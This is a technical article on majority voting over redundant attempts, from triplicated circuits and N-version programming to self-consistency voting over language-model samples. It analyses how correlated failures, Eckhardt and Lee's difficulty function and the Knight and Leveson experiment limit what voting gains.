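# Majority voting over repeated AI outputs and the independence problem from N-version programming

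## Voting over several programs or several answers

Majority voting is a way to get a dependable output from undependable attempts. A system does the same task several times and returns the result that most attempts agree on. Engineers applied it first to electronic circuits and then, from the 1970s, to computer programs that separate teams wrote for the same job. In the 2020s it became routine to put the same question to a language model many times and keep the most common answer. In every setting, a vote removes a mistake only if most of the other attempts avoid it, so the value of voting depends on how often the attempts go wrong on the same task.

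"Majority vote" can refer to two rules. A strict majority vote returns the answer that more than half of the attempts gave, or nothing if there is no such answer. A plurality vote returns the most frequent answer, however small its share. Writers on language models often say "majority" when they mean plurality. The two rules give the same result when an odd number of voters choose between two possible outputs. They can differ with forty free-form answers to an arithmetic problem, where nine matching answers may be enough for a plurality but a majority requires twenty-one.

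### From triplicated circuits to separately written programs

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea of checking a calculation by doing it twice to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner. Lardner recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers" (who were people at that time), and preferably having them use different methods.

The electronic form goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a "majority organ" that takes three inputs and outputs the value that most of them share. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how such a device could make computers more reliable in space and military equipment, where repair during operation was impractical. Three identical modules receive the same input, and a voting circuit passes on the output that at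 least two of them produce. If each module works with probability R, and the modules fail independently, the probability that the trio works is R³ (all three work) plus 3R²(1 − R) (exactly one fails), which simplifies to 3R² − 2R³.

According to the formula, triplication gives no improvement when R is below 0.5, and it helps more the closer R is to 1. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore advised voting over small parts that were already reliable. A computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission reaches 95% if its designers divide it into 60 modules and triplicate each one, assuming the voting circuits never fail.

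Independence was a reasonable approximation for parts that break at random, though even there it had exceptions: an aircraft once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. For software it fails at once if the three programs are copies. A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is a wrong output on a particular input. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain, a program that has failed on some input will fail whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, until somebody removes the fault. Chance enters through the inputs, because nobody can predict which one will arrive next. A program's failure probability is thus the share of inputs on which it fails, weighted by how often each occurs in use. Three copies contain the same faults, and on the same inputs they fail together. (Copies have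 some value against failures that depend on the passing state of the machine. In one set of Tandem computers, two copies running slightly out of step tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused.)

N-version programming replaces the copies with programs that different people write. Avizienis began work on it at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975, calling it "redundant programming", and he and Chen proposed it under its present name later in the decade. A coordinating team specifies what the program must do but not how, and two or more programming teams each write a version. The teams may not talk to one another and must send any questions to the coordinators in writing. These rules are meant to prevent what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", such as through a casual conversation or a flaw in a shared manual. A project can also require the teams to differ in training,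 algorithms, programming languages or tools. When the system runs, a supervising program gives every version the same input, compares their outputs at set points, allowing for small numerical differences, and returns the consensus. The hope was that people working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

The technique was soon used in real equipment, mostly with two versions, which can detect a disagreement but not settle it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnected if two programs differed by more than a threshold, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. A rival design, the recovery block, came out of research that Brian Randell started at Newcastle in 1970. It runs one version, applies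 an acceptance test to the output, and runs another version only if the output fails. Because there is no vote, the design relies entirely on the acceptance test to detect errors.

### The calculation under independence

Two events are statistically independent if one occurring does not change the probability of the other, so the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. People also call two teams "independent" when they merely do not communicate, which causes confusion, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that only the statistical sense has a formal definition. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, separates two assumptions that the everyday sense tends to blur. One is that separate development produces different faults and so makes coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, less likely. The other, which Bishop calls much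 stronger and which the textbook calculation needs, is that failures are independent, so that an engineer may multiply their probabilities.

Suppose each attempt fails independently 10% of the time. A majority vote of three fails if exactly two attempts fail, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, or if all three do, which has probability 0.001, for a total of 2.8%. With five attempts, at least three must fail, which has probability 0.86%. In general, for an odd number n of attempts that each fail with probability p, the probability that the vote fails is the sum of C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

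| Attempts | Independent, each fails 1% | Independent, each fails 10% | Independent, each fails 60% | Each fails 10%, always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 2.8% | 64.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.00099% | 0.86% | 68.3% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.000034% | 0.27% | 71.0% | 10% |

In the left-hand column, three programs that each fail once in a hundred runs would make a system that fails about three times in ten thousand, with no improvement in the programs themselves, which explains the enthusiasm. Knight and Leveson report a suggestion that projects could skip elaborate development procedures and buy mail-order software from hobbyists. They summarize the promise as a failure probability roughly proportional to the Nth power of a single version's. Strictly, that describes the chance that all N versions fail, whereas a majority of three is lost when two fail. The table,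 however, counts every such case as a system failure, even though two wrong outputs may differ. If they do, the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm, which in a railway signal is much better than a wrong answer.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, uses the same sum to calculate the chance of success instead of failure. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the jury grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, names this theorem as the basis for voting over a language model's answers.

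### How one model gives several answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge after a few words and end in different answers. Each answer produced this way is called a sample.

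Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, which is then proportional to exp(z/T). If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at T = 0.5 and 67 to 33 at T = 2. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) treats T = 1 as the model's unmodified distribution and T = 0 as greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding is useless for voting because every run would in principle return the same text. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied but each one somewhat less reliable. Some schemes vary the temperature from one sample to the next, but according to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a single fixed value remains standard practice.

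The person running the vote cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Nette's guide for software developers, *Options and Reasoning Effort*, warns that other vendors' models accept the setting but silently ignore it.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, a technique known as chain of thought. They sampled 40 such chains for each question and returned the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% with one greedy answer and 74.4% with the vote. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, did no better, at 74.1%. The method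 needs answers that software can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it does not carry over directly to essays.

Wang and colleagues called their rule a majority vote, but their formula picks the most frequent answer, which makes it a plurality vote. They hypothesized that correct chains of reasoning, even when varied, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with well under half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time, yet the correct answer still wins the vote because the model's errors are diverse. In triplicated hardware, where every module outputs 0 or 1, voting among modules that unreliable would make the result less reliable than a single module's output.

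The guide also lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of self-consistency. This holds for questions where the model's most likely answer is correct. As samples are added, a plurality vote converges on the most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and one particular wrong answer has 40%, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

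Best-of-n draws n answers, as majority voting does, but returns the one that a scorer or checker rates highest. The scorer may be a second model, and the checker may be a set of tests that the answer has to pass, which makes the method similar to Randell's recovery block. Its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of problems on which at least one of the n samples is correct, which the programming literature calls pass@n. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its tries, ten samples contain at least one solution with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

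Coverage can rise very high while the returned answers hardly improve. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a small Llama 3 model on MATH, a harder set of word problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but the best improvement in accuracy from any selection method they tried, including plurality voting, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had correct answers among its samples, but often too few to win a vote. When a program could check each answer, the extra coverage did lead to more solved problems. On a collection of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 56% with 250 attempts per issue, against 15.9% with one.

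### What the attempts have in common

Voting over samples repeats the design of N-version programming with attempts that are far cheaper to produce. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used techniques for running language models. According to the paper, people use it because they expect an uncertain model to scatter its answers, and so take agreement as evidence of correctness.

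However, the attempts differ much less. Separate teams have different people and often different methods, even if they share a specification and perhaps some textbooks. Samples from one model share the same weights, training data and prompt, and differ only in their random draws. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) studies a case in between, in which 23 models write whole programs in three languages from one specification.

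For a fixed prompt, the draws are statistically independent, which no one could guarantee for two programming teams. The table above therefore applies to any single question, using the model's failure probability on that question. Applied to a set of questions using the average failure rate, it can be badly wrong. Suppose a model gets nine questions in ten right on every try and the tenth wrong on every try. A single sample fails on 10% of the questions, and so does a vote of any size. A second model, with a 10% chance of error on each question, also fails 10% of the time with one sample, but a vote of three cuts that to 2.8%. Real models behave at least partly like the first. *Model Capability Dominates* notes that the same model with the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem with human programmers, whose separately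 written programs failed together far more often than independence allows.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the fraction of the gain expected under independence that a vote delivers. With three attempts that each fail 10% of the time, the expected gain from a majority vote is 7.2 percentage points. A vote that still fails on 6.4% of inputs has delivered half of that gain, and one that fails on 10% has delivered none. The fraction has to be measured, both for separately written programs and for repeated answers.

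## Theory of why separate attempts fail on the same inputs

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a probability model on this observation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. Eckhardt and Lee had human programmers in mind, but their model fits the repeated answers of a language model better.

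### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee treat a version as a random draw from the population of all programs that programmers might write to the specification, and an input as a random draw weighted by how often each input occurs in use. For every input x, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the "intensity of coincident errors", and later writers call it the difficulty function.

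In this model, separate development means that the versions are separate draws from the population. For a given input x, knowing that one version fails does not change the probability that another fails, so two versions both fail with probability θ(x)². This property, called conditional independence, is already a generous assumption. Littlewood and colleagues remark that advocates of the technique might regard it as an ideal that real teams cannot reach.

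In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the quantity of interest is an average over inputs. Writing E for that average, weighted by how often each input occurs, a single version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

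The term E[θ]² is what an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The variance is never negative, so this estimate is too low whenever θ varies. Eckhardt and Lee prove that, for any number of versions, assuming independence gives the right result if and only if θ has the same value on every input that can occur. They doubt that many real applications satisfy this condition.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.6. One version fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6% of them. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.069², or 0.48%, which is too low by a factor of more than seven. The actual rate is higher because a failure by one version makes it more likely that the input is hard. When the first version fails, the probability that the input is hard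 rises from 10% to 87%, and the probability that the second version also fails rises from 6.9% to 52%.

Whether versions fail independently depends on the spread of θ, not its average. Highly reliable versions can still fail together far more often than independence predicts. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues with five possible inputs and four possible programs, a random program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a random pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected under independence. Conversely, unreliable versions can be nearly independent. Eckhardt and Lee imagine tossing two coins under conditions that make tails 40% likely half of the time and 60% likely the other half. Both coins land tails in 26% of trials, compared with 25% under independence.

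These probabilities describe the average pair. Two particular programs may have faults that never affect the same input, and so never fail together. According to Eckhardt and Lee, such a pair does not refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove a coin biased. A project that has built one pair also cannot use the model to determine that pair's reliability.

The difficulty θ can vary between inputs for reasons unrelated to what confuses programmers. Bishop describes programs whose output is 1 if any of several conditions is true. An error in calculating one condition affects the output only if all the others are false, because otherwise the output is 1 anyway. Suppose that two versions make internal errors independently, at rates a and b, and that the other conditions are all false on a share P₀ of inputs. The versions then fail at rates of P₀a and P₀b, and both fail together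 at a rate of P₀ab, which is 1/P₀ times the product of their failure rates. If P₀ is 10%, they fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though their internal errors are independent. Bishop calls this error masking and expects some of it in every program that reduces many values to fewer.

For programs that people write, θ(x) is mostly a theoretical quantity. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating it for a single input would take a large number of separately written programs, and projects rarely have more than three. (van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, did estimate difficulty functions, from a programming competition that had collected more than 2.5 million entries.)

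### Two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the populations differ. If one team must use method A and another method B (different languages, say, or different ways of testing), each method has its own difficulty function. On a fixed input the two versions still fail independently, with joint probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

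P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

With two different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the running example, suppose 10% of inputs are hard for each method, but not necessarily the same 10%. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the versions fail together on 3.6% of inputs, as before. If half of them are the same, the versions fail together on 1.9%, and if none are, on 0.13%, well below the 0.48% for independence. The rate matches independence when one in ten of A's hard inputs is also hard for B, which is the overlap that chance alone would produce.

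Bishop reports one way a negative covariance can arise. In a project on nuclear reactor protection, two programs contained faults in similar functions, but one program's wrong output was always 1 and the other's was always 0. Since the correct output is either 1 or 0, the two programs could never both be wrong on the same input. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They expect largely the same inputs to be hard for most methods.

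Even with a positive covariance, the two versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This is because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most halfway between E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair can still do worse than the better of the two unmixed pairs, so a manager with one good method and one poor one may be right to use the good one twice. Littlewood and Miller also show how to distribute methods in systems that fail only if every version fails. With five versions and three equally good methods, using A and B twice each and C once is better than using A three times and B and C once each.

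Majority voting has no such guarantee. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for two-out-of-three systems except under conditions that nobody can verify in practice, and Littlewood and colleagues add that mixing methods can make such a system worse. For example, suppose there are three methods and three special inputs, each of which makes up 1% of use. Versions from method A fail with probability 0.9 on the first and second special inputs, those from B on the second and third, and those from C on the first and third. No version fails on anything else. A single version from any method fails on 1.8% of inputs. A majority vote of three versions from method A fails on 1.94%. With one version from each method, two of the three versions are prone to fail on each special input, and the vote fails on 2.43%. Spreading out the failures reduces the chance that all three versions fail, but a majority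 vote fails when only two do.

### Repeated samples as random draws

Eckhardt and Lee's population of programs was hypothetical, and they admitted that few experiments would ever select versions strictly at random. Repeated sampling from a language model does select answers strictly at random. For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, the population is the model's probability distribution over answers, each sample is an independent draw from it, and θ(x) is the probability that a single answer to question x is wrong.

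For language models, θ(x) can also be measured. If 60 of 100 samples are wrong, the estimate of θ(x) is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.05, and taking more samples makes the estimate more precise. The same measurement with human programmers would require a hundred teams.

The match depends on how the system produces its answers. If each run can read the earlier answers, the draws are no longer independent. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *When More Sampling Hurts* that attempts that share a long opening resemble each other more than attempts that diverge early. The model also assumes that inputs arrive independently with stable frequencies, which is no safer to assume for chatbot questions than for aircraft sensor readings.

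If a language model writes three programs instead of answering directly, and the system reuses them for every later input, their joint failure rate may be well above or below the average that the theory describes. A system that draws three new answers for every question doesn't depend on one fixed set, so its failure rate approaches that average over many questions.

### Majority votes over easy and hard inputs

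Eckhardt and Lee first calculate the probability that a vote of N attempts fails on a fixed input x. The attempts are independent on that input, so the binomial sum from the previous section applies, with θ(x) as the failure probability of each attempt. They then average that sum over all inputs to get the system's failure probability.

The table does this for the running example, in which 90% of inputs have θ = 0.01 and 10% have θ = 0.6. Each question has two possible answers, so any two wrong samples agree. The third column applies the binomial sum to the average failure rate of 6.9%, as if every input had the same θ.

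| Samples | Vote fails | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 0.30% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 0.067% |
| Very many | 10% | 0% |

A majority vote over three samples barely reduces the overall failure rate, and a vote over seven fails more often than a single sample. On easy inputs, voting works as textbooks describe, and three samples reduce failures from 1% to 0.03%, but those inputs caused few of the failures even without voting. On hard inputs, where a sample is more likely to be wrong than right, three samples raise the failure rate from 60% to 64.8%. With a very large vote, the failure rate falls to zero on easy inputs and rises to 100% on hard ones.

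A vote reduces failures on inputs where θ is below one half and increases them where θ is above, by equal amounts at equal distances from one half. For example, a vote among three versions lowers a failure probability of 0.4 by 4.8 percentage points and raises one of 0.6 by the same amount. Eckhardt and Lee use this symmetry to show that a vote fails no more often on average than a single version if inputs with θ at any given distance below one half are at least as common as inputs with θ the same distance above it. The simplest way to meet this condition is for no input to cause more than half of the population to fail. An average failure rate below one half is not enough, as the running example shows with an average of only 6.9%.

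As attempts are added, the failure rate of the vote approaches the share of inputs on which θ exceeds one half, plus half the share on which it equals one half. The rate can fall at first and then rise. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which seven versions were best and adding more made the system less reliable, and in the running example the best number is three.

With milder assumptions, voting can reduce failures substantially but still far less than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they assumed that 98.98% of inputs cause no version to fail and that no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. A single version then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A vote of five reduces this rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas independence predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion runs would take seventeen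 versions, rather than the five needed under independence.

In these figures, as in the earlier table for independent attempts, a vote fails whenever most attempts are wrong, even if the system could raise an alarm. Eckhardt and Lee chose this definition because they had flight control in mind, where they assumed there might be no safe state to fall back on.

### Condorcet's jury theorem under shared error

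Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors are independent and each is right with the same probability p above one half, a larger jury is more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

If jurors vote independently and each is right with probability p, a larger jury is more reliable when p exceeds one half. Adding two jurors to an odd-sized jury can change the verdict only if the existing jurors are split by a single vote. The new jurors then overturn a correct majority if both are wrong, and an incorrect one if both are right. The probabilities of spoiling and correcting the verdict are in the ratio 1 − p to p, so correcting it is more likely. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches 1 by the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half.

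*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that a majority of n independent voters, each correct with probability p > ½, is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as n grows. The running example has an average accuracy of 93.1%. If its samples were independent across questions, thirteen of them would guarantee a failure rate below 1%, but the real vote's failure rate never falls below 6.5%.

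*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes the mistaken assumption that votes are independent to a confusion between two kinds of independence. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to one another do not influence each other's votes, but their votes are still statistically dependent if something influences all of them, such as a lying witness, a shared way of thinking or a hot courtroom. If one juror is mistaken, the evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be mistaken too. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List explain that Condorcet's assumption requires the defendant's actual guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the jurors share a later common cause, the body of evidence, so adding jurors cannot correct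 for evidence that points the wrong way.

One remedy is to assume independence only after fixing the common causes. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* conditions on all the circumstances that affect several voters, which it calls the group's "decision problem". For a language model, the corresponding step is to fix the question. Independence is then plausible, but Condorcet's conclusions now require voters to be right more than half of the time on every decision problem, including the misleading ones. *Jury Theorems* calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. In the running example, the samples are right 93.1% of the time when the question is left open, but they are not independent. Fixing the question makes them independent, but on the hard questions they are right only 40% of the time, so neither description satisfies both of Condorcet's assumptions.

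The entry avoids this problem with a weaker assumption, "tendency to competence". For any given distance from one half, voters' chance of being right must be that far above one half at least as often as it is that far below. This is Eckhardt and Lee's condition for safe voting, restated in terms of success. Under this assumption, adding voters never makes the group less accurate on average, but its accuracy need not approach 100%. Aksu similarly finds that, as voters are added, shared causes of error keep the failure rate from approaching zero if and only if those causes can push voters' chance of being right below one half. In the running example, the failure rate approaches 10%, the share of inputs that are hard.

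### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarize dependence among attempts in a single number, the error correlation ρ. It is zero if failures are independent across inputs and one if all attempts fail on exactly the same inputs. Write s for the average failure rate E[θ]. Two attempts on the same random input have covariance E[θ²] − s², which is Var(θ), and each has variance s(1 − s). Hence

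ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)).

Some papers, including Bay and Yearick's, define θ as the chance of success. The formula gives the same ρ either way. In the running example, the variance is 0.0313 and s(1 − s) is 0.0642, so ρ is about 0.49.

Now draw n samples on a random input and take the fraction that fail. If the samples were independent across inputs, this fraction would have variance s(1 − s)/n. In fact, the number of failures has n variances of s(1 − s) and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs(1 − s), and dividing their sum by n² gives a variance of s(1 − s)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That equals the variance for independent samples if there were only

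n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective number of votes. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ, and it passes half of that limit at about n = 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, no number of samples is worth more than ten independent ones. In the running example, three samples are worth 1.5, seven are worth 1.8, and the limit is 2.05.

Bay and Yearick take the formula from survey sampling, where interviewing everyone in a household yields less information than interviewing the same number of strangers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for estimates that share errors.

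When measuring how often a model fails, an effective number of two means that testing it on 100 questions with forty samples each gives about the same precision as testing it on 200 questions with one sample each. The repeated samples give a precise failure rate for each of the 100 questions, but most of the uncertainty comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Using the same 4,000 samples to ask 4,000 different questions once each would give a much more precise estimate.

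However, the effective number of votes describes the precision of an average and does not by itself give the accuracy of a vote. In the running example, going from three samples to seven raises the effective number from 1.5 to 1.8, but also raises the vote's failure rate from 6.5% to 7.1%. The correlation measures how widely θ varies, while the outcome of a vote depends on which inputs have θ on the wrong side of one half. Eckhardt and Lee had a related objection to an earlier model that used a single correlation factor. They doubted that one number could capture the chance of identical wrong outputs, which probably differs from input to input.

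### The most common answer

The analysis so far assumes two possible answers per question. With more than two, a plurality vote can be correct even if most samples are wrong, so the accuracy each sample needs for voting to help is no longer one half.

On a fixed question, a model gives each possible answer with some probability. Suppose one answer is more probable than any other, by a margin m over the runner-up. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability. Once every share is less than m/2 away from its probability, the most probable answer wins a plurality vote. With enough samples this becomes practically certain, whether or not the answer is correct. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of the vote therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the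 modal ceiling.

On the remaining questions, a large enough vote is almost always wrong, even if the model often produces the right answer. The hard inputs of the running example behave this way. One sample is right 40% of the time, a vote of five 32% and a vote of seven 29%. Meanwhile the chance that at least one sample is right rises from 40% to 92% and then 97%. A perfect checker could use those correct samples, but a vote discards them. (A scoring model falls somewhere in between, depending on how well it ranks the answers.)

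In another version of the example, only the wrong answers change. On the hard inputs, the right answer keeps its 40% probability, but three different wrong answers have 20% each. A single sample still fails 60% of the time, so θ, ρ and the effective number of votes are unchanged. But the right answer is now the most common one, so the vote, with ties broken at random, becomes more accurate with each increase in the number of samples in the table.

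| Samples | Effective number of votes | Vote fails, one wrong answer | Vote fails, three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 1.8 | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Very many | 2.05 | 10% | 0% |

Two systems with the same accuracy per sample and the same error correlation thus end up at opposite extremes on the hard inputs. Predicting the result of a large vote requires knowing how the wrong answers are distributed, which a record of right and wrong samples does not show. A strict majority rule would not benefit from the scattered errors, because the right answer's share of the samples still approaches 40%. If θ is below one half, the right answer is certain to be the most common one, but it can also be the most common when θ is one half or more.

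The number of samples a vote needs depends on the margin. Aksu shows that if the right answer's probability exceeds that of each of the M − 1 wrong answers by at least m, a plurality vote over n samples fails with probability at most (M − 1)exp(−nm²/2). In the example with three wrong answers, m is 0.2, so 286 samples are enough to guarantee a failure rate below 1% on the hard inputs. The number actually needed is lower because the bound is conservative.

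Bay and Yearick suggest a different guide, the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers. They advise stopping when the number of samples is of that order, because by then the vote has mostly settled. This rule can stop far too early when two answers are close in probability. With probabilities of 51% and 49%, the effective number of answers is about two, but the vote needs about 13,500 samples to return the more likely answer 99% of the time.

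### Samples that are both independent and correlated

Repeated samples from one model are independent draws when the question is fixed. Across a set of questions, their failures are correlated, because all the samples for a given question share that question's difficulty. Papers that call the samples independent and papers that call them correlated can both be right, since they may be describing these two different cases.

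Bay and Yearick separate the two effects in a formula. Let ρ_b be the correlation that comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and ρ_w any dependence that remains among samples on the same question. The total is

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w.

For fresh draws on a fixed prompt, ρ_w is zero by construction, and the measured value was also close to zero. The correlation therefore all comes from ρ_b, which depends on the set of questions as well as the model. If a benchmark contained only the hard inputs of the running example, all with θ = 0.6, its samples would have a correlation of zero, and voting would still lower accuracy. Adding the easy inputs raises the correlation to 0.49 without changing the model.

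"Correlated" can also describe the answers themselves rather than their correctness. When the example has only one possible wrong answer, two samples that both fail on a hard input always agree. With three equally likely wrong answers, they agree only a third of the time, although the correlation between their failures is the same.

Putting a benchmark's average failure rate into a formula for independent attempts overstates coverage, in addition to distorting estimates of vote results. In the running example, the all-wrong rate for five samples (the share of inputs on which all five fail) is 0.78%, while the average failure rate raised to the fifth power is 0.00016%.

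## The Knight and Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others, but it cannot show how often real programs do so. Knight and Leveson set out to measure this. In two earlier experiments, researchers had taken agreement between two versions as proof that both were right, which hides any error the versions share. Other experiments found common errors but were not designed to test independence. Knight and Leveson suspected that the independence assumption was false because people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes, for example at boundary cases. They presented their first results at a symposium in 1985 and published the full paper in January 1986.

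### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The programmers were students in graduate and final-year undergraduate classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for the "launch interceptor" problem, a simplified anti-missile system from an aerospace company.

The program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the fifteen results in pairs, following rules supplied with the input, to fill a 15-by-15 table of true and false values. From the table it derives fifteen more values, and it signals a launch only if all fifteen are true. That makes 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 output values for each input.

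The Research Triangle Institute had already used this problem in a three-version experiment and had found ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. The earlier experiment had also produced false alarms, because programs that did the same arithmetic in different orders got slightly different numbers. The new specification therefore required every program to compare real numbers using a supplied function that checked only the six most significant digits.

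Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference book, as separate companies might. Students sent questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Nobody prescribed a development method. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. On average, students spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging and testing it.

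Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, using fifteen computers at intervals between May and September 1984. A "gold" program, which had already run on several million inputs in the earlier experiment, supplied the correct answers. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's, or if it raised an error such as taking the square root of a negative number.

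Each input represents an unusual radar event, since most real scans look just like the one before. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would represent about twenty years of operation. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports that the coordinates ranged from −40 to 40, were not uniformly distributed, and were rounded to the nearest 0.1. The rounding matters for one of the faults described below, because three random points with unrounded coordinates would almost never lie exactly on a straight line.

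### Reliable programs that failed together

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Most of the programs did better than expected by their programmers, whose estimates ranged from 75% to 100%.

Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. On two of those inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once.

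Programs written on opposite sides of the country failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain these coincidences. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs. Another Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs also failed on all 71.

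### The test of independence

With 27 programs and a million inputs, some coincident failures would occur even if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson therefore calculated how many to expect. They assumed that each program i has a fixed probability pᵢ of failing on a random input, which they estimated from its failure count. Under independence, the probability that no program fails on a given input is the product

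P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that program i alone fails is P₀ with the factor (1 − pᵢ) replaced by pᵢ. Adding this up over all the programs gives the probability of exactly one failure:

P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

Whatever remains is the probability that more than one program fails:

Pmore = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

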